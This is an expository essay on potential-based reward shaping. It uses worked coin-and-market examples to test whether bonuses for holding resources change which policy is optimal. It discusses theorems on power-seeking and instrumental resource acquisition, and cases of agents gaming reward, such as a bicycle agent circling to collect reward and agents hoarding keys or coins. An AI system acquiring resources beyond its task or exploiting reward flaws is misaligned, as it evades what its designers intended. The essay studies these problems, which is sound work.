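# Potential-Based Shaping as a Test for Reward Bonuses That Pay Agents to Hold Resources

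## Task rewards, shaping bonuses and resource holdings

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Reward shaping adds extra rewards to those that define the task, so that the agent learns faster. In simulated economies, trading games and strategy games, experimenters often give these extra rewards for holding money, stock or territory, which are easy to count and which successful agents usually have in plenty. The agent may then learn to keep money when the task requires spending it. Potential-based shaping is a theory about which extra rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged, so experimenters can also use it to find rewards that may be rewarding an agent for its wealth.

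### States, actions and returns

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto describes an agent and its environment interacting over discrete time steps. At each step, the agent receives a representation of the current state and chooses one of the actions available in that state. One step later, it receives a real-valued reward and enters a new state.

The usual model of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In an economic environment, the state includes the agent's holdings, meaning the money, stock, units or territory it controls.

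A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the sum of all the rewards that follow, with later ones counting for less:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 contributes 10 if it comes at once, 9 if it comes a step later and 8.1 a step after that. Two functions record what an agent can expect. V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and following the policy afterwards. An optimal policy is one that achieves the highest possible V in every state. An asterisk marks the values that go with optimal behaviour, and they satisfy

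Q*(s, a) = E[r + γV*(s′)] and V*(s) = the largest Q*(s, a) over all actions a,

where s′ is the next state and E stands for the expected value. To act optimally, the agent takes an action with the highest Q* wherever it is. Two actions can tie, so an environment may have several optimal policies.

### Eight coins and one project

A very small environment can show most of what can go wrong with a resource bonus. An agent holds 8 coins and has two actions, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. "Spend" buys a project worth 10, uses up the coins and ends the episode. "Keep" earns nothing and leaves the agent with the same choice at the next step.

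The coins earn no reward themselves and are valuable only for what they buy. An agent that keeps its coins forever therefore has a return of 0, while one that spends them at once has a return of 10, so spending at once is optimal. Keeping the coins for one step and then spending them gives Q*(keep) = 0.9 × 10 = 9, and after seven such delays the project adds less than 5 to the return.

The 10 for the project is the base reward, R, which defines the task and is the standard against which any change in the optimal policy is judged. A shaping bonus, F, is an extra reward that the experimenter adds during training, so that the agent learns from R + F instead of R alone. In the eight-coin environment, a bonus for holdings has a weight c, the amount of reward it gives per coin. The question is how different ways of giving c affect the choice between "Spend" and "Keep".

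An agent acting at random will find the project within a few steps, so it doesn't need a bonus here. In a large simulated economy, though, the agent may have to buy materials, hire workers and make a product before it receives any base reward, and random actions will rarely complete that sequence. A bonus for money gives the agent something to learn from in the meantime. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe the general procedure as learning a policy on an MDP with a modified reward and then using it on the original, "with varying results". The slides present a 1999 paper of the same name by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. According to the paper's abstract, the optimal policy stays the same if the bonus for moving between states is a difference in some potential function of those states (in the discounted form, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)).

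### Two reasons to pile up coins

For chess, the study notes *3.2 Goals and Rewards* recommend a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with nothing for capturing a pawn, because an agent rewarded for captures may pursue them even when this loses it the game. An agent rewarded only for winning will also capture material when that helps it win, so an observer who sees a single capture cannot tell which reward the agent has.

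An agent may accumulate money because its holdings help it earn base reward later, which gives them instrumental value, or because the bonus rewards the holdings directly. A holdings leak is the part of a bonus that makes holdings worth more to the agent than the base reward they help it earn.

A variation on the eight-coin environment shows how many coins the base reward alone can lead an agent to accumulate. Suppose the project costs 8 coins, the agent starts with 5, and a third action, "Work", adds one coin per step and earns no reward. The optimal policy is to work three times and then spend, for a return of 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29. With 6 coins the optimal value is 8.1, with 7 it is 9, and with 8 it is 10. Each coin up to the eighth raises the optimal value, so the agent gathers it without a bonus. A ninth coin adds nothing because there is nothing left to buy, so the base reward would not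 explain an agent that kept working for one.

The point at which coins stop being useful is obvious in an environment this small, but it is harder to identify in a market with uncertain prices and many possible purchases, where the task may require a large reserve.

### When keeping options open is optimal

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) give the best-known formal results on this kind of instrumental value in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They fix an environment's states, actions and transitions, vary the reward function, and ask how many reward functions make a given action optimal.

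To compare the options that different actions leave open, they use visit distributions. Following a policy from some state yields one such distribution, a list of how often the agent will occupy each state, with later visits discounted. From a dead end only one distribution is available. From a state with several onward routes there are several. They then define the power of a state as a normalised average of how well an agent could do from there across a range of reward functions:

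POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the factor in front keeps the quantity from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is drawn independently at random between 0 and 1, a dead end has power 1/2, the expected value of one draw. A state where the agent can stay or move to a neighboring state and stay there has power 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws.

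Their result on keeping options open compares two actions, a and a′, under two main conditions. First, the visit distributions available after a must contain a copy of those available after a′, meaning the same set with some pairs of states swapped. Second, the agent must be able to reach the states that can follow either action only by taking a or a′ (or an equivalent action) at this point. Then a tends to be optimal over a′ for every γ from 0 to 1.

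Here, "tends to" means that, for any reward function, at least as many ways of reassigning its values to the states make a optimal and a′ not as make a′ optimal and a not. Equal counts satisfy this definition, so the result alone can be weak. It is stronger if a also offers an option that is uniquely best for some reward function, because then it is false that a′ tends to be optimal over a.

Few environments have such neat symmetry at every discount factor, so Turner and colleagues prove a second theorem for agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future (the limiting case γ = 1). Given two groups of final conditions, such agents tend to end up in the one that contains a copy of the other, provided that neither group shares states with the remaining possibilities. It follows that they tend not to settle permanently in any given state. In Pac-Man, for example, death leads to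 a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of alternatives. For most reward functions, the average-optimal policy therefore avoids immediate death, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's score.

This result gives an agent reason to avoid committing itself to a bad purchase, but it doesn't prove that optimal agents hoard. Suppose the agent can spend its coins on one of three projects, each leading to its own final state. It can then either hold the coins for ever or finish in one of those three states. If these four outcomes have different rewards and the agent maximises its long-run average reward, each outcome is best in a quarter of the possible ways to assign the rewards. Holding the coins for ever is therefore the wrong choice in the other three quarters, where the agent does better to buy a project.

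### From options to resources

Saving can still follow from the same reasoning when a larger balance makes more projects possible. But Turner and colleagues do not prove that optimal agents accumulate resources. They conjecture it for γ close to 1, extrapolating from their results. They also show that an action leading to more power can be less likely to be optimal. In one small environment with random rewards, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the first is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. The theorems also cover optimal policies in finite, fully observed environments, whereas the policies that agents actually learn are rarely optimal.

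Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions the step from options to resources, which he finds asserted without extended argument. He also doubts the method of counting reassignments of an agent's values. An agent maximises the values it has, and we cannot predict its action from the fact that most shuffled versions of those values would favour a different one. His strongest example replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of connected, harmless states that the agent can never leave. Nothing important has changed, but the count now favours entering the network. The result can therefore depend on how finely the modeller divides up the states.

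This is a serious objection to using the theorems to predict how unknown future agents will behave, which is the use Thorstad criticises. It matters much less to an experimenter who knows the base reward, because they can work out directly what that reward makes optimal without counting the alternatives.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, comes closer to the case of money. He uses finite decision trees, does not restrict which final outcomes the agent prefers, and compares positions by the lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that each makes available. If one position extends the other's lotteries in every direction, an agent with almost any goals will prefer it. Having more of an all-purpose resource such as money, energy or compute can improve a position in this way, though Tarsney admits that this claim is heavily idealised. Real choices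 usually close off some possibilities while opening others, and then the options cannot be ranked by power. Spending 8 coins on the project rules out other purchases and keeping them delays the project, so one cannot say which is better without knowing the agent's goals.

Tarsney also concludes that an agent may rationally make a sacrifice, or risk a bad outcome, to reach a more powerful position. So experimenters who see an agent sacrifice something for money can't infer from this that it values money for itself. The working agent above, for example, gives up three steps for its coins but has no interest in coins as such.

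### What hoarding can show in an experiment

Accumulation alone is therefore not evidence of a holdings leak. A learned policy may also hoard when neither the task nor any bonus rewards hoarding. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys but, in environments with many keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Collecting keys had been useful in training, and the agent kept doing it when it no longer helped. He regards this as a failing of very simple systems, but agents in small economic simulations are often that simple.

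The distinction matters when researchers train agents to study acquisitiveness. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether agents rewarded only for completed projects come to amass money. Training is slow, so the researcher adds a bonus for coins, and the agent hoards. If the bonus rewards hoarding, the experiment doesn't show whether project rewards alone would have led to it. The agent may also be hoarding because coins help it complete projects, and watching it won't separate the two causes. The researcher has to examine the bonus or compare the agent with one trained without it.

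Whether a bonus changes the optimal policy depends on the base reward. If a trading agent's task is to finish with as much money as possible, a payment for final money is the task reward itself. The same payment to an agent whose task is to complete projects may change which policy is optimal. The theory does not determine which of these tasks the experimenter should set. The experimenter has to specify the base reward before training begins, because one chosen after the agent has started to hoard can make almost any bonus look harmless.

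## The policy-invariance theorem

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It was rewarded during the part of each lap when it rode towards the goal and lost nothing during the rest, so it could keep collecting rewards without ever reaching the goal.

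Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four positions with a goal at the end. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If each move towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward and a step back give a total reward of 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and the agent can repeat the pair forever. The fix is to assign the positions values of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and set the bonus for each move to the new position's value minus the old one's. A step forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a step back now has a bonus of −3, so the round trip gives a total reward of −2, the same as without bonuses. The general condition for undiscounted tasks, given by Parr (2024) in *Shaping*, is that the bonuses around any cycle of states must add up to zero.

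### The theorem and its conditions

The four values in Klassen's row are an example of a potential, Φ, which is a function that assigns a number to each state. A potential-based bonus has the form

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the learner's own discount factor. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that, with such a bonus, every policy that is optimal for R + F is also optimal for the base reward R, and the other way round. This property is policy invariance. They also traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that lack this form.

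Under the theorem, the potential can be any real-valued function of the state, even a badly chosen one, and the experimenter need not know the environment's transition probabilities. In undiscounted tasks (γ = 1), every policy must also eventually reach a final state that gives no further reward, and the potential of that state must be zero. Experimenters normally also set the terminal potential to zero in discounted tasks that end, so that no part of the bonus is left over when the episode stops.

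### Subtracting the potential from every value

One proof starts from the equation for Q* under the base reward, with V*(s′) written out as a maximum over the next actions a′:

Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)].

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. On the right, also add γΦ(s′) and take it away again, which changes nothing. Since Φ(s′) is the same whichever action the agent takes next, the subtracted copy can go inside the maximum:

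Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

Now write Q′ for Q* − Φ. The equation becomes

Q′(s, a) = E[R + F + γ max Q′(s′, a′)],

which is the equation for the optimal values of an agent that learns from R + F. In a discounted task with finitely many states it has only one solution, so Q′ must be that agent's optimal Q.

The bonus therefore lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s). If "Spend" is better than "Keep" by 3 without the bonus, it is also better by 3 with it. An action that was best in its state is still best, and tied actions still tie.

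### Adding up the bonus over a whole run

The second proof follows the bonus along a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Discounted in the usual way, the payments are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the −γΦ(s₁) that comes from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels against the third, and so on down the line. After T steps only the two ends remain:

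γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this with a conservative force in physics, where the energy needed to move an object depends on where it starts and finishes, not on the route. In a discounted task that never ends, the first term also shrinks to zero if the potential is bounded, leaving −Φ(s₀). It may not shrink to zero if the potential depends on wealth that can grow without limit. In the bounded case, the agent cannot change the total bonus because it does not control where it starts.

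This proof shows that the theorem covers bad policies as well as optimal ones. Potential shaping lowers the value of every policy from a given starting state s₀ by the same Φ(s₀), so it preserves the ordering of all policies, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. A policy that falls short of the optimum by 0.5 under R + F also falls short by exactly 0.5 under R.

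Some bonuses keep the optimal policy but change this ordering. Suppose an agent can choose one of three projects, worth 10, 5 and 4, and a bonus adds 2 to the last. The first project is still the best, so the optimal policy is the same. But an agent that hasn't discovered the first project will now prefer the project worth 4 to the one worth 5. A potential-based bonus can't cause this reversal. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that it may be prudent to preserve the whole order when the learning algorithm might not find the best policy.

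### Wealth as a potential

An experimenter worried about hoarding can still include money in the potential, and the eight-coin environment shows why. Let Φ = c × coins, so the potential is 8c while the agent holds all eight coins and 0 once it has spent them.

If the agent spends its coins at once, its bonus is 0.9 × 0 − 8c = −8c. If it keeps them for a step, its bonus is 0.9 × 8c − 8c = −0.8c, even though its holdings have not changed. If it keeps them for ever, it receives −0.8c at every step, and the discounted total is −0.8c ÷ (1 − 0.9) = −8c, the same as for spending them at once. An agent that keeps them for one step and then spends them receives −0.8c now and −8c a step later, for a discounted total of −0.8c − 7.2c = −8c.

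| Policy | Base return | Total bonus | Sum for c = 1 | Sum for c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend at once | 10 | −8c | 2 | −30 |
| Keep once, then spend | 9 | −8c | 1 | −31 |
| Keep for ever | 0 | −8c | −8 | −40 |

Only the differences between the sums affect the choice, and those are the same in both columns. The sum for spending at once is 10 higher than the sum for keeping forever, whatever the value of c.

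The discount factor in front of Φ(s′) penalizes the agent for holding idle coins, and this penalty exactly cancels what the agent would gain by delaying their loss.

The variation in which the agent starts with 5 coins and can work for more shows how the same bonus helps during learning. The first step of work takes the agent from 5 coins to 6 and pays 0.9 × 6c − 5c = 0.4c. The next two steps pay 0.3c and 0.2c. An agent that has never seen the project therefore gets some encouragement to earn. When it spends the 8 coins it pays 8c back. Discounted to the start, the whole sequence comes to

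0.4c + 0.27c + 0.162c − 5.832c = −5c,

which is −Φ for the 5 coins it began with.

The step from 8 coins to 9 also earns a positive bonus, of 0.1c, although this agent has no use for a ninth coin. If the agent then buys the project and the episode ends with a terminal potential of zero, it loses 9c one step later, worth 8.1c now. Its total bonus is −8c, the same as if it had never earned the ninth coin, and it has delayed the project for no gain. Someone who inspected only the step from 8 to 9 might mistake its bonus for a holdings leak.

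Wealth is a reasonable potential when it roughly tracks how well the agent is placed to earn base reward. Klassen points out that the ideal potential would be V*, since all the optimal values under R + F would then be zero. Suppose the potential is the working agent's optimal values, which are 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10 for 5 to 8 coins. Each useful step of work then earns 0 (the first earns 0.9 × 8.1 − 7.29 = 0), and spending earns 10 − 10 = 0. Keeping 8 coins idle earns 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. Every mistake earns a negative reward immediately, so the agent can choose well by looking only one step ahead.

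A designer doesn't know V* in advance, since training is meant to find it, but can often estimate it. In one test environment that Klassen describes, an agent crosses a grid, receiving a reward of −1 for each step, and each attempted move succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8 gives roughly the number of steps still needed, and the potential is minus that number. In another, the agent must pick up numbered flags in order, and the potential rises with each flag it collects. A designer could likewise make the potential rise as an agent completes the stages of an economic task, such as buying materials and hiring workers.

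A potential of c per coin is a cruder estimate of V*. It rises with V* up to the eighth coin but keeps rising after V* levels off. Such errors can slow learning, as Parr warns, but they do not change the optimal policy.

### When a bonus is not potential-based

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If F cannot be written as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for any potential Φ, then adding F changes which policies are optimal for at least one combination of transition function and base reward.

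Suppose, for example, that two routes lead away from the same state and never meet again, and that the discounted bonus totals 3 along the first and 1 along the second. In a discounted task that never ends, no potential could produce this difference, because the total would have to be −Φ(s₀) on both routes. If the base reward totals 1 more on the second route, that route is better by 1 without the bonus and worse by 1 with it. Any difference between the bonus totals, however small, allows the same reversal, because a base reward can favour the route with the smaller bonus by less than that difference.

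Jenner and colleagues show that knowing something about the environment, for example that an agent can't go from 5 coins to 500 in a single step, does little to weaken the converse. They allow only environments that respect a given list of impossible moves. Potential-based bonuses are still the only ones that are safe for every remaining environment and every base reward, if the list leaves room for what they call distinguishing actions. This condition means that wherever two different states can follow the current one, the agent must have different actions that could lead to them.

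The word "every" matters because a bonus that isn't potential-based can still be harmless in a particular task. In the eight-coin environment, for example, a bonus of 1 for choosing "Spend" isn't potential-based. "Keep" returns the agent to the same state and carries no bonus, so 0.9Φ − Φ would have to be 0, which makes the potential of holding 8 coins zero. The terminal potential is also zero, so the bonus for "Spend" would have to be 0, not 1. Yet the bonus does no harm, because it raises the return from spending at once from 10 to 11, and spending at once was already optimal.

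If the base reward instead makes the project worth −0.5, the same bonus does change the optimal policy. The agent should keep its coins forever and earn 0, but with the bonus it earns 0.5 by buying the project.

A bonus that fails the test may still be harmless, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it, so the experimenter has to check the particular environment. In one small, fixed environment, a direct calculation can replace the guarantee. In a simulated economy that draws new prices or a new map for each episode, the experimenter would have to repeat the calculation for every draw, because a bonus that is harmless on most draws may still do damage on a few.

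### Bonuses that are safe in one environment

Skalse and colleagues work out exactly which changes to a reward leave the optimal policies unchanged when the transition probabilities are fixed. Potential shaping is only one of many such changes, partly because an agent that maximises its expected return is affected only by the average reward for each action in each state. If an experimenter shifts reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average, all the Q-values stay the same. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution, where S′ is the next state.

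Suppose that "Work" produces a coin only half the time, and that the experimenter adds 1 when a coin arrives and subtracts 1 when it doesn't. The bonus averages zero, so it doesn't change the optimal policy, even though it looks like a reward for acquiring coins. It also isn't potential-based. A failed attempt to work and a decision to keep both leave the agent with the coins it had, so a potential-based bonus would have to be the same for both. This bonus is −1 for the failed attempt and 0 for the decision to keep.

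Whether this bonus is safe depends entirely on the odds of success. If the experimenter makes the environment easier, so that work succeeds three times in four, the bonus averages 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 per attempt, and an agent with nothing left to buy has a reason to go on working. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, wherever the transition probabilities differ between two environments, a redistribution that is harmless in the first can give an action any average reward in the second. Potential shaping remains harmless when the transition probabilities change, because its telescoping sum does not depend on them. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) therefore treats rewards that differ only by a potential as equivalent even when the dynamics change.

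The full condition for a fixed environment uses a function Ψ that plays the part of a new value function. A changed reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as R if and only if some Ψ satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal under R. The bonus of 1 for spending passes. Put Ψ at 11 for the state with 8 coins and at 0 for the end. Spending gives 10 + 1 + 0 = 11, which is equality, and keeping gives 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, which falls short as it should.

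This condition is exact, but applying it requires knowing which actions are optimal, and in a large environment these are usually unknown. One can often tell from a bonus's formula whether it has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Preserving the order of all policies is a stricter requirement. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards rank every policy in a fixed environment the same way if and only if one can turn the first into the second by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant. For this reason, some measures of the distance between reward functions ignore potential shaping. No combination of the three transformations can produce the bonus that made a project worth 4 look better than one worth 5, although that bonus left the best project in first place.

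### A potential as a starting guess

If a potential-based bonus leaves every comparison between policies as it was, it is fair to ask how it can speed up learning at all. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gives a precise answer for Q-learning, a method in which the agent keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects one entry after each step. The correction is

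Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where r is the reward received and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence.

Wiewiora compares two learners. One receives the potential-based bonus and starts with a table Q₀. The other receives no bonus, but starts with Φ(s) already added to every entry for state s. Suppose that both have the same experiences and that, so far, their entries have changed by the same amounts. The second learner's table is then still higher by Φ, and the bracket in its next correction is

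r + γ max (Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)) − Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Taking Φ(s′) out of the maximum gives r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), which is the first learner's bracket with the bonus included. The next correction is therefore the same for both learners, and by induction all later corrections are too.

The two tables always differ by Φ(s), but this doesn't affect behaviour if the agent chooses actions by comparing the entries within a state. For example, the agent could always take the action with the highest entry, take that action most of the time and a random one otherwise, or use the softmax rule, which favours an action more the further its entry is above the others. Under any of these rules, the two learners have the same probability of taking each action at every point in training.

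In the eight-coin environment, Φ = c × coins therefore acts as an initial guess that 8 coins are worth 8c, which the agent can revise with experience. A bonus that rewards holding resources differs because the agent keeps receiving it however much it learns.

A bad initial guess can still take time to correct. Let c = 2, so that the learner without a bonus begins with an estimate of 16 for both actions, and let α = 0.5. If it tries "Spend" first, the estimate for spending falls to 16 + 0.5 × (10 − 16) = 13. The estimate for "Keep" is still 16, so a learner that always takes the action with the higher estimate now keeps its coins. Each time it does so, the estimate for keeping falls by 5 per cent, to 15.2, 14.44, 13.72, 13.03 and then 12.38. The learner spends again only after the fifth step. With continued exploration the estimates settle at the correct values, 10 for spending and 9 for keeping,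 but an experimenter who stopped training during those five steps would see an agent holding on to its money under a potential-based bonus. With c = 1 both estimates begin at 8 and trying "Spend" first raises its estimate to 9, so the learner has no such phase.

But a high starting estimate doesn't always slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier results on tasks where the agent has to find a goal before it can learn anything useful. Starting estimates below the true values can make search time grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, estimates that start too high keep the growth polynomial, because each action the agent tries turns out worse than estimated, so it moves on to one it has not tried. The best weight for a wealth potential therefore depends on learning speed, which the invariance theorem does not address.

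Wiewiora's equivalence is also narrower than the theorem. He proves it for Q-learning with a table of separate entries, and states that it extends to Sarsa (the method that Randløv and Alstrøm used) and related methods. For discrete states, he recommends using the potential as the table's initial values and dropping the bonus. He leaves continuous states to future work, and a potential may still offer something there that initial values can't. His proof does not cover neural networks, which most large simulations now use, and in which correcting the estimate for one state changes the estimates for many others.

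The invariance theorem does not depend on the learner in this way, because it concerns which policies are best in the environment, not how an agent finds them or whether a particular training run succeeds in doing so. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, restates the guarantee for potentials that stay fixed during training and then examines when it still holds in current deep-learning systems. The complications include the reuse of stored experience and the rescaling of rewards during training.

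## Potentials that change with actions, time, prices and other agents

The invariance theorem covers a potential that depends only on the current state and stays fixed during training. Designers of economic simulations often want less restricted potentials, because the value of stock changes with its market price and an agent's position may depend on what its rivals own. Researchers have extended the theorem to such potentials, mostly by reusing the telescoping sum, in which every potential except the first and last cancels.

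Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, give a general condition for episodes that end. If the last step leads to time N, the bonuses from time t onwards, discounted to time t, add up to

γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φₜ.

The optimal policies stay the same if the expected value of this remainder does not depend on the agent's action at time t. This condition holds in the original theorem because Φₜ depends only on the agent's current state and the final potential is zero.

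### Stock at market prices

A time-varying potential gives the bonus

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s),

where the agent occupies s at time k and s′ at time k + 1. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, credit this form to Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko, who proved in 2012 that it has the same guarantee as a fixed potential. The designer has to read each potential at the moment the agent occupies the state. What the agent loses on leaving a state then matches what it gained on arriving there, and the two cancel however much the potential changes later.

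A bonus based on market prices can easily leave out the effect of price changes. Suppose the price of a good alternates between 10 and 4, and an experimenter tries to reward the agent for the value of its stock with the bonus pₜ(qₜ₊₁ − qₜ), the current price times the change in the number of units held, with no discounting. If the price were constant, this would be a potential-based bonus with Φ = pq. When the price changes, it omits the change in value of the units the agent already holds. The table compares it with the correct bonus, pₜ₊₁qₜ₊₁ − pₜqₜ, for an agent that buys one unit at 10 and sells it at 4.

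| Step | Price before and after | Faulty bonus | Correct bonus | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy one unit | 10, then 4 | +10 | +4 | −10 |
| Sell it | 4, then 10 | −4 | −4 | +4 |
| Whole cycle | 10, then 10 | +6 | 0 | −6 |

Under the faulty bonus, the agent gains 6 in reward every time it loses 6 in cash. The two amounts are equal because the bonus is the money the agent spends on stock minus the money it gets back. If the base reward is trading profit and the bonus has weight c, the agent learns from (1 − c) times its profit, so it does best by losing money whenever c is above 1. If the base reward is for completed projects, an agent with a steady income can pay for the losing trades indefinitely.

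Using the later price for both the old and the new stock doesn't solve the problem. The same cycle then gives 4 − 10 = −6, and the opposite cycle, buying at 4 and selling at 10, gives +6. This version at least favours profitable trades, but it still adds a reward for trading, which an agent with a project to complete could pursue for its own sake. The bonus has to value the old stock at the old price and the new stock at the new price. With γ = 0.9, the correct bonuses are 3.6 and −4. The second comes a step later, so the discounted total is 3.6 − 0.9 × 4 = 0.

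A designer can also add cash to the potential. Suppose an agent with 20 in cash buys a unit at 10 and the price then falls to 4. Its wealth drops from 20 to 14. Without discounting, it receives −6 when the price falls and nothing when it sells at 4, so the feedback on the loss is immediate. If the terminal potential is zero, its bonuses for the whole episode still add up to −20, whatever it trades.

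If the price is part of the state, pq is an ordinary potential and the original theorem is enough. The time-varying version is needed when prices follow a schedule outside the state, or when the designer revises the potential during training. Forbes and colleagues note that initial Q-table values cannot replace it, since they would have to account for later changes in the potential.

An agent that cannot observe the price may also learn less reliably. If each of its eight coins has a potential of 1 at some times and 2 at others, spending them appears to be worth 10 − 8 = 2 when the potential is 1 and 10 − 16 = −6 when it is 2. If the agent happens to try "Spend" mostly when the potential is 2 and "Keep" mostly when it is 1, its averages will make spending look worse than it is. Adding the price to its observations removes this source of error.

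### Advice about actions

Sometimes a designer has advice about what an agent should do with its money but no good estimate of what the money is worth. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, let the potential depend on the action as well as the state:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a′ is the next action. The remainder of the telescoping sum is now −Φ(s, a), which does depend on the agent's choice. The optimal values become Q*(s, a) − Φ(s, a), so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before it compares actions.

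Without this correction, advice can have the opposite of its intended effect. Suppose a designer tries to encourage spending in the eight-coin environment by assigning a potential of 3 to "Spend" and 0 to "Keep". Spending then earns a bonus of −3, which lowers its value from 10 to 7. The value of keeping for one step and then spending remains 9, with 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from the bonus for keeping and 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 from spending a step later. An agent that compares 7 with 9 puts off the purchase and faces the same comparison at the next step. If it adds the potentials back, it compares 10 with 9 and spends.

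The correction is simple for a learner that chooses actions by comparing Q-values. Many current methods instead adjust action probabilities directly, so the designer would have to build the correction into the policy itself.

### Converting any bonus into a potential

Advice often comes as a plain bonus, such as 2 each time the agent chooses "Keep", and the designer may not know a potential that would produce it. In 2015 Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any such bonus into a potential-based one. While the agent learns its Q-values, it also learns a second value function Φ(s, a), using the bonus with its sign reversed as the reward. The shaping bonus is then γΦₜ₊₁(s′, a′) − Φₜ(s, a). Once Φ has settled, this difference equals the original bonus on average. They argued that the agent needs no correction when it chooses actions if Φ starts at zero.

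Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, show that this argument fails. At any moment, the current potential, Φₜ, shifts the agent's values, so starting the potential at zero removes the shift only at the first step.

If the bonus for keeping coins is 2 and the agent always keeps them, the learned potential of "Keep" settles at −2 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = −20. The agent then earns 0.9 × (−20) + 20 = 2 on each further step, which is the designer's original bonus. Keeping forever is worth 20 and spending is worth 10, so the agent hoards. Adding the current potential back gives 20 − 20 = 0 for keeping and leaves 10 for spending, so spending correctly ranks above keeping.

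The correction also works in practice, but it can slow learning. In one test, an agent had to cross a two-by-two grid while the advice rewarded it for moving away from the goal. Harutyunyan's method did not converge to the optimal policy, even with more exploration, but the corrected version did. When the advice favoured moving towards the goal, however, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues explain that good advice makes Φ more and more negative during training. The agent adds back the latest Φ, which is lower than the Φ that shaped its earlier rewards, and this discourages the advised actions.

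Their alternative is policy invariant explicit shaping, or PIES, which leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the base reward and Φ from the reversed bonus, and it prefers the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero, after which only the base reward affects the agent's choices. In the eight-coin environment, delaying the project by one step reduces the return by 1 and the advice adds 2ξ, so hoarding stops being attractive once ξ falls below 0.5.

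In the experiments, PIES reached the optimal policy despite bad advice. With good advice, it learned faster than an unadvised agent, both on a 20-by-20 grid and in a task of balancing a pole on a cart. But the researchers chose C to suit the advice, using 5 for bad advice and 50 for good in the two-by-two grid. An experimenter who doesn't yet know whether a bonus encourages hoarding can't choose C this way. The guarantee also applies only after the weight reaches zero, so training has to continue until the agent abandons habits it learned from the bonus.

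### Past events and knowledge

A potential can also depend on what has already happened. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, use the history h of the states an agent has visited:

F = γΦ(h′) − Φ(h).

The potential Φ(h) is a constant times the number of subgoals the agent has achieved. The agent cannot change its past, so the remainder −Φ(h) is the same for every action and the optimal policy does not change.

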